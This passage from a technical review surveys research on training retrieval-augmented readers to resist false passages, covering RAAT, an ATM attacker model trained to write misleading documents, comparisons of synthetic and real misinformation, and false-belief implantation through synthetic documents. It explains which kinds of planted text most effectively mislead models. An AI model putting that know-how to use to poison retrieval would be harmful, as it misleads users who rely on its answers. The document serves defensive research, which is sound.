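Careful mixing may also matter less for stronger models. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (2025) compared adversarial training and different ways of selecting training documents across models of different sizes. The benefit of complex methods fell sharply as models became more capable, and strong models generalized well even after training on randomly selected documents. The results of Amiraz and colleagues fit this pattern, since on WebQA hard training added 7.6 points over ordinary training for the 3-billion-parameter reader and 3.0 for the larger one. But learning to ignore an unhelpful document is easier than learning to doubt a convincing one, and the much stronger models that Luo and colleagues tested in 2026 still usually adopted false answers.

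Several of the choices have no ablation in any of these papers. Tu and colleagues varied the share of false passages in testing but did not compare readers trained with different shares. Lee and colleagues varied only the layout of the prompt. None of the papers tests whether training works better with passages in fixed or random order, or with false passages that agree with or contradict each other. None varies only the share of clean contexts, so the best share is unknown.

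## What is gained by adapting false passages to the reader as it trains?

The training sets described so far are fixed: as in RbFT, the trainer builds all the contexts in advance. A fixed false passage stops being useful once the reader reliably answers correctly in spite of it. Suppose the correct answer is a single token (a word or part of a word), and the reader gives it probability *p*. The usual training loss is −log *p*, and each training step pushes the reader towards that token with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the push becomes fifty times weaker.

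As the loss on a false passage falls, training on it changes the reader less, even if the reader has only memorized the answer or learned to spot an artifact. A new false passage that defeats this shortcut would raise the loss again. Adversarial training tries to supply such passages automatically, by choosing or writing them based on what currently misleads the reader.

### Training on the worst context

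Ordinary training minimizes the reader's average loss over the contexts in the training set. Adversarial training minimizes its loss on whichever context is worst for it:

min over θ of E[ max over *c* in *C*(*q*) of *L*(θ; *q*, *c*, *a*) ]

Here θ is the reader's weights, *q* is a question, *a* is its target answer and *C*(*q*) is the set of contexts allowed for *q*. E is the average over training questions. The loss *L* is the average of −log P over the answer's tokens, where P is the probability the reader assigns to each token given the question, the context and the earlier tokens. The worst context depends on θ, so it can change with every update.

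The choice of *C*(*q*) matters most. If it is a handful of ready-made contexts, a program can try them all, but the reader may still run out of new ones to learn from. If it contains anything a language model might write, the supply is endless, but nobody can find the single most damaging text, and many of the worst ones may be texts that no person would write.

### Choosing the hardest of four contexts

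Fang and colleagues took the first approach in a method called RAAT, short for retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training. Every question has four contexts:

- the gold passage alone
- the gold passage and an irrelevant passage on the same subject
- the gold passage and a passage retrieved for a different question
- the gold passage and a false passage, which they made by entity substitution

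At each step, RAAT computes the reader's loss in each of the four contexts and uses the largest to update the weights. If the reader assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 to the correct one-token answer in these contexts, the losses are 0.11, 0.51, 0.22 and 1.20. RAAT uses the 1.20 from the false passage, whereas ordinary training on all four would minimize their average, 0.51.

Always training on the worst context could make the reader specialize in one kind of bad passage, so Fang and colleagues added a penalty for uneven performance. The loss becomes

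*L*max + 0.1 (*L*max − *L*min)²,

where *L*max and *L*min are the largest and smallest of the four losses. In the example, this is 1.20 + 0.12 = 1.32. The reader can also reduce the penalty by doing worse on the easiest context, which is an odd thing to reward, though the results show no sign of harm. A further task trains an added layer to classify which of the four kinds of context the reader has received.

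They trained Llama-2-7B on 4,500 questions, with 9,000 updates in all. The method mostly selected contexts with a false passage or an irrelevant one on the same subject. These are the exact-match scores on 3,000 test questions:

| Reader | Gold only | Gold + unrelated | Gold + same subject | Gold + false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.8% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 38.4% |
| Trained on gold passages only | 74.0% | 72.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
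| Trained on a fixed mixture of all four contexts | 80.2% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| RAAT | 83.1% | 82.7% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

The fixed mixture accounts for most of the improvement. On average, it scored 10.1 points higher than training on gold passages, and RAAT added another 2.5. Only part of RAAT's gain comes from choosing the hardest context. Removing the classification task lowered the score by 0.5 points, and removing the penalty lowered it by 0.7. If these effects add up, choosing the hardest context contributed about 1.3 points.

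Fang and colleagues also plotted the trained reader's internal states, and they see the result as indirect support for the method. Contexts with a false passage formed a distinct group, while the other three kinds lay close together. But a program had made every false passage by swapping an entity, so a reader that had only learned to detect swaps could produce the same plot. RAAT can't correct this, because it only chooses among existing passages and doesn't write new ones that lack signs of a swap.

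### Training an attacker to write the passages

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, trained a second language model, the attacker, to write false passages for the reader. The reader was Llama-2-7B-chat and the attacker was a Mistral chat model of similar size. They first fine-tuned the reader on ordinary question answering, with and without passages, and on picking out the passage that contains the answer. Then they ran up to three rounds of these steps:

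1. The attacker receives a question and one highly ranked passage to imitate. Its instructions are to write a closely related but misleading document. It writes several for each question.
2. A program measures how badly each document, on its own, misleads the current reader.
3. The most and least misleading documents for each question form a pair, and the attacker trains to write more like the first and less like the second.
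4. A program adds all the fabricated documents to the retrieved ones and shuffles the list. The reader trains to give the correct answer anyway.

The second step uses perplexity, which equals exp(*L*), where *L* is the loss defined above with the fabricated document as the only context. A document that halves the probability of every token in the correct answer doubles the perplexity. RAAT and ATM therefore both favor contexts that give a high loss on the correct answer, but RAAT selects from four contexts, while ATM trains a model to generate contexts that raise this loss.

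The attacker learns through direct preference optimization, a method for training on pairs of better and worse outputs. Let *w* be the more misleading document and *l* the less misleading one. If *A* is the probability that the current attacker writes a document and *A*₀ the probability that the original attacker does, the loss is

−log σ( β log [*A*(*w*) / *A*₀(*w*)] − β log [*A*(*l*) / *A*₀(*l*)] ),

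where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the attacker comes to favor *w* over *l* more strongly than it originally did. The constant β controls how closely the attacker stays to its original behavior.

The reader's loss has two parts. Let *D* be the retrieved list and *D*′ the list after the attack. Then the loss is

−Σ log P(*aₜ* | *q*, *D*′, earlier tokens) + α Σ KL(*Pₜ* ‖ *P*′*ₜ*),

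where both sums run over the tokens of the correct answer. The first part rewards that answer. In the second, *Pₜ* and *P*′*ₜ* are the reader's predictions for token *t* with *D* and with *D*′, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. This part penalizes the reader for changing its predictions because of the attack. The default value of α was 0.2.

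*Towards AI Search Paradigm*, a 2025 design for an AI search system, uses the same alternating scheme.

### How much of ATM's gain comes from adapting?

Each test context held five Wikipedia passages and five fabricated ones. Mixtral-8×7B wrote the fabricated ones, except in the last row of the table, where Llama-3-70B did. The reader never trained on PopQA questions.

| Exact match | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
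|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.3% | 49.5% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| TriviaQA | 57.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 58.2% |
| WebQuestions | 44.9% | 46.5% | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| PopQA | 34.1% | 42.1% | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3-70B fabrications | 41.4% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 46.3% |

In the algorithm that Zhu, Yan and colleagues give, the attacker and the reader learn from the same batch of fabricated documents. The original attacker writes the first round's batch, so the reader doesn't train on a trained attacker's passages until the second round. The first round therefore shows the effect of ordinary machine-written false passages. Any further change in the second round combines the effect of the attacker's training with that of more training on fresh text.

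The second round of training raised the score on Natural Questions by 4.7 points, more than the first round did. It lowered the score on PopQA by 4.4 points, and the best reader on that dataset was the one trained without any passages from a trained attacker. Zhu, Yan and colleagues didn't include a reader trained for three rounds against an unchanging attacker, the comparison that would isolate the effect of adaptation.

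The experiments that removed parts of the attack covered only the first round. Without fabricated documents, the reader's F1 score on Natural Questions (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) fell from 58.9 to 54.4. Without shuffling, it fell to 56.7. The second drop is some evidence for training with passages in random order, but neither result shows whether training the attacker helps.

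The second part of the reader's loss seems to matter more than adapting the passages. With α set to 0, three rounds raised exact match on Natural Questions only from 46.3% to 48.1%, compared with 53.7% at the default setting. The attacker was still adapting, so adaptive passages did little by themselves in this test. Using the same penalty with fixed false passages might produce much of the gain with less computation.

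RAAT also did well in this test, even though it had not been trained on machine-written false passages. It scored 48.1% on Natural Questions and 45.1% on WebQuestions, both below ATM's best, but its 60.6% on TriviaQA was above ATM's score in every round.

### Results with newer readers

Later comparisons used ordinary search results with no planted falsehoods, so they measure the side effects of training more than resistance to false passages. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied ATM and RAAT to two newer models and measured the share of responses that contained the reference answer, averaged over three datasets and two retrievers. ATM raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 45.7% without training to 48.8%, and Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 49.2%. RAAT raised Llama to 47.5% but lowered Qwen slightly, to 47.9%. The recipe of Yoran and colleagues, which uses a fixed mixture without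 false passages, reached 47.1% with Llama and 47.5% with Qwen.

*Revisiting Robust RAG* reports weaker results for RAAT. RAAT's loss gave Llama-2-7B an average exact match of 40.6%, about the same as the 41.1% from training with one randomly chosen search result per question. With Llama-3-8B, training with random passages was clearly better, scoring 48.3% against 44.3% for RAAT's loss. Emphasizing the worst context may keep a capable reader from learning to use good ones.

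Neither method clearly helps stronger readers more than weaker ones on ordinary results. These tests can't show whether stronger readers still gain resistance to false passages.

### Revising the context instead of retraining the attacker

A more recent method targets systems that search several times before answering. In *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a reward model to score the accuracy of the reader's responses. They then revise the context to lower that score, using "text gradients", which are written suggestions that guide changes to a text as numerical gradients guide changes to a model's weights. They alternate this step with reinforcement learning that trains the reader to raise the score again, moving from easy contexts to harder ones.

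Ren and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on predetermined noisy contexts is not adaptable enough for long, complicated ones, and they report better results with their own method in several noisy settings. Their method sensibly starts with easy contexts, because a reader that fails on every context has no successful answers to learn from. But the score depends on how accurate the response is, so this method too rewards changes that make the reader fail, whether or not a person would find the result believable.

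### What adaptation costs

ATM takes a lot of compute. Zhu, Yan and colleagues updated all the weights of both models on 16 A100 graphics processors, and they list the long training time as a limitation. In every round, the attacker generates several documents per question and the reader scores each one. RAAT needs less compute because it has no attacker to train, though it still computes four losses per question. ATM's documents may also be less useful for training a better reader later, because the attacker wrote them to exploit the old reader's weaknesses.

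Training can be unstable too. When Zhu, Yan and colleagues raised α to 0.5, exact match on Natural Questions fell in every round and ended at 41.7%, below its starting point. Even at the default setting, the best round differed between datasets. Deciding when to stop therefore requires a separate set of questions, and the PopQA results suggest that these should come from outside the training datasets.

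Searching for high losses also tends to find labeling errors. For example, a reader that sensibly believes the Buffalo Bills passage from MacNoise has a high loss because the reference answer is outdated. In a fixed mixture this is one bad example among many, but RAAT would probably select it, and ATM would train the attacker to write more passages like it. The usual checks on false passages therefore matter more in adaptive training, and the trainer must repeat them for every new batch.

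Shortcuts can also be removed without adaptation. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained search agents on fixed variants of a document collection. Some variants contained several paraphrased copies of a false claim, and others contained the same text with the true answer substituted, so neither the wording nor the number of copies revealed which claim was true. With eight false copies in the collection, their agents abandoned a previously correct answer for the planted one about 30% of the time. Seven existing agents did so at least 30 percentage points more often. Yang and colleagues also changed the reward and taught the agents to keep searching, so the improvement can't be attributed to the matched wording alone. Still, their result shows that large gains are possible without an adaptive attacker.

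The hardest problem to detect is an attacker whose output gradually stops resembling anything people write. Zhu, Yan and colleagues followed the attacker's output for one question, which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars* (Padmé Amidala). At first the attacker wrote about rumors of a secret second role. Later it wrote that Portman had played "Dutchess Satine Kryze", and finally "Padmé Naboo", whom the passage distinguishes from a senator called "Padmé Amidicla".

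Zhu, Yan and colleagues regard these names as increasingly misleading, and the reader's rising loss supports that view. But perplexity measures only how unlikely the correct answer becomes, so a passage that leaves the reader uncertain can score as well as one that leads it to a particular wrong answer. Only β restrains the attacker, by keeping it close to its original style. We can't tell from one question how common the drift toward garbled names is. But a person who got the role wrong would probably name another real character, so a reader trained on "Padmé Amidicla" may get better at rejecting garbled names without getting better at rejecting that kind of mistake.

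## How do synthetic false passages differ from misleading text on the web?

Synthetic false passages tend to be blunter than misleading text on the web. They usually state a wrong answer outright, with little hedging, and contradict something the reader model has learned. Real pages more often mislead by leaving something out, describing a different year or place from the one in question, or presenting an opinion as fact. But some real falsehoods are also blunt, and an attacker who writes them with a language model will produce much the same text as someone making training data.

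The most detailed comparison comes from DRUID, a dataset of real search results. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 1,329 claims, mostly from fact-checking sites. One is a rumor that colored blocks on toothpaste tubes show whether the ingredients are safe. For each claim they searched Google and Bing, took the most relevant paragraphs from up to four pages, and added the fact-checker's summary if there was one. Crowd workers then judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or didn't settle it. This produced 5,490 claim-passage pairs.

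"A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation" compares DRUID with two synthetic collections. CounterFact consists of single sentences, half of them with a swapped fact, such as "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". ConflictQA, by Xie and colleagues, contains many passages written by ChatGPT.

| Feature | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average passage length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
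| Passages that repeat the claim word for word | 50% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Share of the claim's names that recur in the passage | 75% | 69% | 56% |
| Passages with a hedge word | under 0.1% | 15.3% | 36.5% |
| Passages that refer to an outside source | 0% | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| Passages that don't settle the claim | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The DRUID averages include both true and false passages, and 41% of the passages come from fact-checking sites, which probably cite more sources than most of the web. The table therefore shows how synthetic passages differ from search results, and only indirectly how they differ from misleading text.

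### Explicitness, length and hedging

Half of DRUID's passages give insufficient evidence about a claim or take no clear stance on it. For example, one claim is that the Sapodilla Cays, a group of islands in the Gulf of Honduras, belong to Guatemala. The retrieved passage reports that Belize has taken Honduras to court over the islands and that Guatemala claims them too. A careless reader could mistake this for support for the claim.

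About 23% of DRUID's passages lean for or against the claim without enough evidence to decide it. Neither synthetic collection contains any such passages. Trainers often discard a synthetic passage unless it clearly supports its wrong answer, so their readers get little training on weak evidence.

DRUID's passages are about 30% longer than ConflictQA's and vary much more in length, even though Hagström and colleagues cut them off at 300 words. Length seems to affect readers, since Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to follow long refuting passages than short ones in both collections.

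Real text seems to be more tentative than synthetic text. A hedge word, such as "probably", appears in 37% of DRUID's passages and 15% of ConflictQA's. DRUID's passages are longer, which gives them more chances to include a hedge word, but if they hedged at ConflictQA's rate, the extra length would raise the share only from 15% to about 20%.

Some real pages are hard to assign to either side. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a page on whether cats can understand human emotions. The page mentions research suggesting that they might, gives expert opinions on both sides, and concludes that cats can't read minds. The dataset labeled the page as supporting the claim, while Gemini 3.5 Flash classified it as contradicting the claim. Such disagreement is less likely with a synthetic passage, because the trainer usually decides beforehand what it should support.

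This ambiguity led to false alarms when Liu and colleagues used Gemini to detect conflicts between passages. Gemini found 94% of the conflicts in sets of real web pages, about as many as in synthetic sets (88% to 94%). But it reported a conflict in 16% of the real sets that had none, compared with at most 6% for the synthetic sets built from false passages.

### Conflict with memory

Synthetic passages contradict the reader's memory more often than DRUID's passages do, but the headline figures are easy to misread. Hagström and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a verdict on each claim without any passage, then checked whether the passage took the opposite side. Llama's memory conflicted with 97.41% of CounterFact's supporting passages, 71.16% of ConflictQA's refuting passages and 58.09% of DRUID's supporting passages. These figures mix supporting and refuting passages, so they aren't directly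 comparable. Here are the rates for both kinds:

| Passages | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting the claim | 97.4% | 28.8% | 58.1% |
| Refuting the claim | 2.6% | 71.2% | 7.1% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 24% |

The 50% rate follows from the design of the synthetic collections. Each claim comes with one passage supporting it and one opposing it, so one of the two always contradicts the model's position. DRUID is not balanced this way, and its combined rate is about half as high.

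Even this comparison depends on the kind of claim. Fact-checked rumors often sound dubious, and for 92% of the refuting passages, Llama had labeled the claim false before it was given the passage, so few of those passages could contradict its answer. Ordinary questions may produce more conflicts, as they did in the experiments by Kortukov and colleagues.

It's less clear whether readers use real and synthetic passages differently. Hagström and colleagues scored how far each passage moved a model towards the verdict it supported. With three worked examples in the prompt, Llama's average score was higher on the real passages in DRUID (0.84) than on the synthetic ones in CounterFact (0.74) or ConflictQA (0.71). With no examples, it was lower on DRUID (0.34) than on the other two (0.57 and 0.56). Since the order depends on the prompt, these averages don't show that synthetic tests generally overstate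 or understate how much readers rely on passages.

### Framing and omission

The RAGuard benchmark focuses more specifically on misleading text than DRUID does. To build it, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, searched Reddit for posts about 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. They classified 11.1% of the 16,331 documents they found as misleading, 16.4% as supporting the correct verdict and 72.5% as unrelated.

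According to Zeng and colleagues, the misleading documents work through framing, omission or biased presentation and rarely contain explicit falsehoods. In one example, the claim is about 2010 and the post is about the start of the COVID pandemic, but the model treats them as contradictory. In another, someone doubts a claim without contradicting it, and the model treats that opinion as evidence. A program that swaps names or dates would not produce either post.

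The misleading documents appear to reduce accuracy sharply. GPT-4o's accuracy was 67.33% without documents and 45.97% with only misleading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 74.51% to 35.98%. Random guessing would score about 50%, since every claim is either true or false.

However, the way the researchers chose these documents exaggerates their effect. They showed GPT-4 each claim with a single document, and labeled the document misleading if GPT-4 then gave the wrong verdict. Suppose GPT-4 ignored the documents and got a third of the claims wrong from memory. A third of the documents would still count as misleading, and a model with the same memory would get every claim paired with them wrong. The labeling procedure doesn't include a test of GPT-4 without the document, so it can't distinguish documents that misled GPT-4 from those paired with claims it would have gotten wrong anyway.

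Zeng and colleagues had two other models repeat part of the labeling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed substantially with GPT-4 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.789), and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed moderately (0.650). The labels are therefore unlikely to reflect only GPT-4's quirks, but models with similar gaps in their knowledge would also agree. The two accuracy figures probably cover different claims, because only 788 of the 2,648 claims have a misleading document, and those may be harder.

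The results with ordinary retrieval avoid this selection. GPT-4o scored 64.80% with one document retrieved from the Reddit collection and 65.90% with five, both within three points of its score without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 4 to 6 points. The harm from real misleading text was much smaller here than in the headline figures.

People may handle these documents better than the models do. On 64 of the claims, two annotators with little knowledge of politics became more accurate when they saw the documents, while two experts stayed about as accurate as before. The models became less accurate. This comparison is suggestive at best because it included only four annotators.

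The newest models in these tests date from 2025. Liu and colleagues studied a related problem in a 2026 model, GPT-5.4-Mini, by giving it real web pages on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. About 51% of the claims in its answers had at least one page in favor and one against, on a measure meant to exclude claims that acknowledge both sides. Instructions to give a balanced answer lowered this only to 50%. A reader that overlooks real disagreement will miss one of the main cues to a falsehood, although overconfidence about contested questions isn't the same as believing a false page.

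### Source

A web page usually has a publisher, and often an author and a date. A synthetic passage usually has none of these, or has invented ones, like the institutions in the collection by Zhu and colleagues.

In DRUID, the type of source predicted a reader's behavior better than features of the text such as length or similarity to the claim. Llama and Pythia, an older model, were more likely to follow a refuting passage if it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suspect that such pages combine several persuasive features, including assertive language and multiple arguments that directly address the claim. Mentioning an outside source made little difference, so adding "according to a recent study" to a synthetic passage wouldn't reproduce the effect.

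Only 3.5% of DRUID's passages came from sites on a published list of unreliable sources, although the list had no rating for the sources of another 26%. Learning to distrust only disreputable sites would therefore help a reader with few of these passages.

### How often real searches return misleading text

In DRUID, 451 of the 1,329 claims (34%) had at least one passage that supported them and one that refuted them. An ordinary search might find fewer conflicts, because DRUID often includes the fact-checker's summary. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier dataset in which 25% of open-domain questions returned contradictory evidence even though the questions were unambiguous.

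Zeng and colleagues report that retrieval returned at least one misleading document for 21.3% of claims when it supplied one document and for 44.8% when it supplied five. The larger figure is puzzling because only 29.8% of the claims have a misleading document of their own. It may include documents that were misleading about a different claim, or it may cover only the claims that have a misleading document, in which case the rate across all claims would be about 13%.

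These rates and the one Hsu and colleagues found for Wikipedia passages all measure different things, and none covers the web as a whole. But they suggest that false passages are usually a minority, whereas half of the extracts in Finetune-RAG were false, and some contexts in RbFT contained only false passages.

### Human and machine writing on the same questions

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested human-written and machine-written misinformation on the same health questions. Of the 49 questions, 27 were about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and 22 were about COVID-19 treatments. Expert assessors had already rated real web documents on each question as helpful or harmful. An earlier project had used a language model to write six more kinds of harmful document.

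The researchers gave each model one document at a time and checked whether its answer matched the medical consensus. These are the shares of correct answers when the question was neutrally worded:

| Document | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
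| Harmful, paraphrased by a model | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpful, with its facts reversed by a model | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| Harmful, written from scratch by a model | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

Documents written from scratch were by far the most damaging. The writer received only the question, a short description and the wrong conclusion. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that working without a source page made the text more fluent and confident, while paraphrases kept the weaknesses of the original pages.

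That doesn't explain why the paraphrases misled models less than the originals did. The paraphrasing model may have softened some of the claims. The sets also weight the questions differently, because there were 175 original documents on general health but 229 paraphrases.

On general health questions, reversing the facts in a helpful document came closest to the effect of real harmful pages. A trainer who wants passages about as misleading as ordinary bad health advice might therefore do better to edit true pages than to write new ones. But similar effects on accuracy don't show that the texts are alike, and on COVID-19 questions the reversed documents misled GPT-4.1 less than real harmful pages did.

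*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) instead tests which kind of misinformation is harder for people to recognize. Ten people judged false political news. They recognized as false 40.7% of the human-written articles, 38.4% of ChatGPT's paraphrases, 24.2% of the versions ChatGPT had rewritten to be more convincing, and 21.4% of the full articles ChatGPT had expanded from a false sentence or two.

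GPT-4 showed the same pattern on political news, detecting 48.6% of the human-written false articles and 22.0% of the expanded ones. On celebrity gossip, it detected at most about 5% of either kind. The machine-written style may also make true articles more believable, but these scores count only false ones.

Both experiments suggest that false text becomes more convincing when a model has more freedom in writing it. Some synthetic passages are more persuasive than misleading text from the web, which is evidence that they aren't too crude to be useful.

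### Can a model tell that a passage is synthetic?

How predictable a passage's text is may reveal how it was made, even when the passage is persuasive. Hagström and colleagues measured this predictability as perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. For Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity was 173 on CounterFact, 7.6 on ConflictQA and 16.1 on DRUID. CounterFact's swapped facts made its text much less predictable than DRUID's real search results, while ConflictQA's passages were more predictable. ConflictQA's lower perplexity may be partly due to its Wikipedia text, which Llama had probably seen in training.

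Whether models use such traces seems to depend on what training rewards. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of synthetic documents making a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The aim was for the models to believe the claim, so training did not reward them for doubting it.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents that supported a false belief. They began with poor documents, some with unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent and more direct strengthened the belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing fictional people and institutions with well-known ones made no difference. The models evidently didn't dismiss text just because it looked artificial. A retrieval-augmented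 reader could behave differently, because these models were trained on the documents rather than given them as retrieved passages.

The synthetic documents had a distinctive style, in which words expressing surprise were much more common than in ordinary web text. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the false fact.

The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate false facts from true ones. Although the model had also learned true facts from synthetic documents, the probes identified most of the implanted false facts and missed only the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes relied on language expressing surprise.

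A reader rewarded for rejecting false passages could learn the same shortcut. The shortcut would be of little use on the web, because someone who sincerely believes that cakes bake at 450°F has no reason to call that temperature surprising.

### Which real falsehoods do synthetic passages match?

| Real falsehood | Closest synthetic passage | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A fabricated answer that an attacker wrote with a language model | A new passage written around a wrong answer | Good |
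| A page that repeats a language model's mistake | A model's own background to its wrong answer | Good |
| A wrong date or number in an otherwise accurate page | Entity substitution or a small edit | Fair, if the wrong detail is plausible |
| An accurate page about another year or a namesake | An altered copy that answers a vaguer question | Fair |
| An outdated account | A true article rewritten with old information | Poor in most training sets |
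| A selective account | An edit that omits a condition | Poor |

Synthetic false passages closely resemble an attacker's text because the attacker and the trainer both ask a language model to write a convincing passage supporting a wrong answer. However, some published attacks also paste the question into the passage to get it retrieved. Amirshahi and colleagues point out that filters can easily spot this repetition. A trainer who places false passages directly into the context may never show the reader passages that contain the question. The attacker may also use a newer model that writes in a different style.

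Outdated accounts are a worse match because the reader may have memorized the outdated claim instead of the true one, the reverse of what usually happens with entity substitution. An old article also has no mismatched details, since everything in it was once true.

When Chen and Shu asked ChatGPT to write outdated or incomplete versions of true articles, it did so 87% of the time. But archived copies of real pages would be a better source of outdated passages, because they contain no traces of a language model's writing. The trainer would still need to confirm that the answer had changed since the page was written.

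Selective accounts are the hardest to imitate. Every sentence in one may be true, so inserting a false detail won't produce one, and a filter that requires a passage to state the wrong answer would probably discard it. Even the misleading edits by Eletter and colleagues may contain ordinary factual errors. Real documents such as RAGuard's posts look like a better starting point, provided that people check which ones are misleading instead of inferring it from a single model's errors.

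## Does skepticism learned from synthetic passages carry over to other falsehoods?

Skepticism learned from synthetic passages carries over to new questions and to false passages written by a newer language model given the same instructions. Readers seem to need further training to handle false passages made by a different method. Results on real misinformation are mixed. Two models trained on synthetic scam notices became much better at refusing real scams, but fake-news classifiers trained on machine-written fakes have often done no better than chance on human-written ones.

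### A reader that learns to flag altered passages

Hong and colleagues trained a reader to flag false passages while it learned to answer questions. The reader, FiD, is a 220-million-parameter version of T5. Its encoder turns each passage into vectors separately, and its decoder uses all the encoded passages together to write the answer. They added a discriminator, a single layer that estimates from each encoded passage the probability *s* that the passage has an altered answer. Training the discriminator also changes the encoder, so the encodings the decoder receives contain some information about whether each passage is false.

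Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

- The answer loss is −log P(*a*), where *a* is the correct answer.
- The labeling loss is −log *s* for an altered passage and −log(1 − *s*) for an unaltered one, averaged over the passages.
- The contrastive loss is −log(Σ e^*s* over the altered passages ÷ Σ e^*s* over all the passages), computed for one question at a time.

The contrastive loss is there because most passages are unaltered, so a discriminator could do fairly well on the labeling loss by calling nearly everything true. Suppose one of five passages is altered. If the discriminator gives each passage a 0.1 probability of being altered, the contrastive loss is −log(1/5), or 1.61. If it raises the probability for the altered passage to 0.9 and leaves the others at 0.1, the loss falls to 1.03.

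In a test on 256 questions with altered passages, average exact match was 38.2% without the discriminator, 43.0% with the labeling loss added, 42.6% with the contrastive loss added and 44.3% with both. The discriminator clearly helped, but the case for using both losses is weak because the gap between 43.0% and 44.3% is only three or four questions.

The next table shows exact match without and with the discriminator. The substituted passages come from a test of 1,830 questions. GPT-4 wrote the MacNoise passages, which come from 256 questions per dataset.

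| Share of passages altered | Substituted, Natural Questions | MacNoise, Natural Questions | MacNoise, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% → 63.2% | 62.5% → 62.5% | 61.7% → 60.9% |
| 15% | 47.7% → 51.8% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 54.3% → 60.6% |
| 25% | 40.0% → 45.6% | 39.1% → 41.4% | 48.8% → 53.5% |
| 35% | 30.6% → 36.4% | 28.5% → 30.1% | 35.9% → 48.1% |

The discriminator barely lowered the reader's score when every passage was unaltered. With 35% of passages replaced by false ones, the reader lost 32.7 points on Natural Questions, and the discriminator recovered only 5.8 of them. It recovered much more on TriviaQA, 12.2 of the 25.8 points lost at the same share.

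It was much better at flagging passages than its gains on Natural Questions suggest. With about a quarter of the passages substituted, 95.8% of the passages it flagged really were altered (precision), and it flagged 64.8% of the altered passages (recall). On MacNoise, precision was 96.6% and recall was 63.1%. So the reader often had a correct warning about a false passage and still gave a wrong answer.

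How the discriminator recognized altered passages matters for transfer, and it probably relied on cues in the text. It processes one encoded passage at a time, so it can't have used disagreements between passages. Memory probably doesn't explain much either, because without passages this reader answered only 14.7% of the questions correctly. It might be able to reject Taiwan as an answer without being able to produce Germany, but that is unlikely to account for a recall of 65%. In substituted passages, the cue may be a new name that fits its surroundings badly. In MacNoise, it may be the style, which the writer was instructed to change.

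### New questions, a newer writer and a different method

Hong and colleagues trained the discriminator on Natural Questions and then tested it on TriviaQA, with substituted passages in both cases. When about 15% of the passages were altered, it caught them almost as well on TriviaQA as on Natural Questions but raised more than three times as many false alarms. Recall fell from 61.3% to 57.8%, and precision fell from 93.6% to 80.4%. These percentages correspond to wrongly flagging 8 of 1,089 unaltered passages on Natural Questions and 28 of 1,081 on TriviaQA.

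Hong and colleagues take the success on TriviaQA as a sign that the discriminator "does not rely on shortcuts or memorization". The result is good evidence against memorization, because the questions were new, but only weak evidence against shortcuts. The same program altered the passages in both datasets, so any trace it left in one would also be in the other.

On MacNoise, the discriminator was trained on false passages written by GPT-3.5-turbo and kept its high precision and recall when tested on passages written by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 is the stronger model, this is encouraging for training against future models. But both models were given almost the same prompt, and an attacker would use a different one.

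Averaged over the four shares of altered passages in the table, the discriminator raised exact match on MacNoise by 1.3 points for Natural Questions and 5.6 points for TriviaQA. One would expect the larger gain on Natural Questions, since only that dataset had supplied training passages. With 256 questions, 1.3 points is about three questions, so the smaller gain may be luck. The 12-point gain on TriviaQA with 35% altered passages is about 31 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

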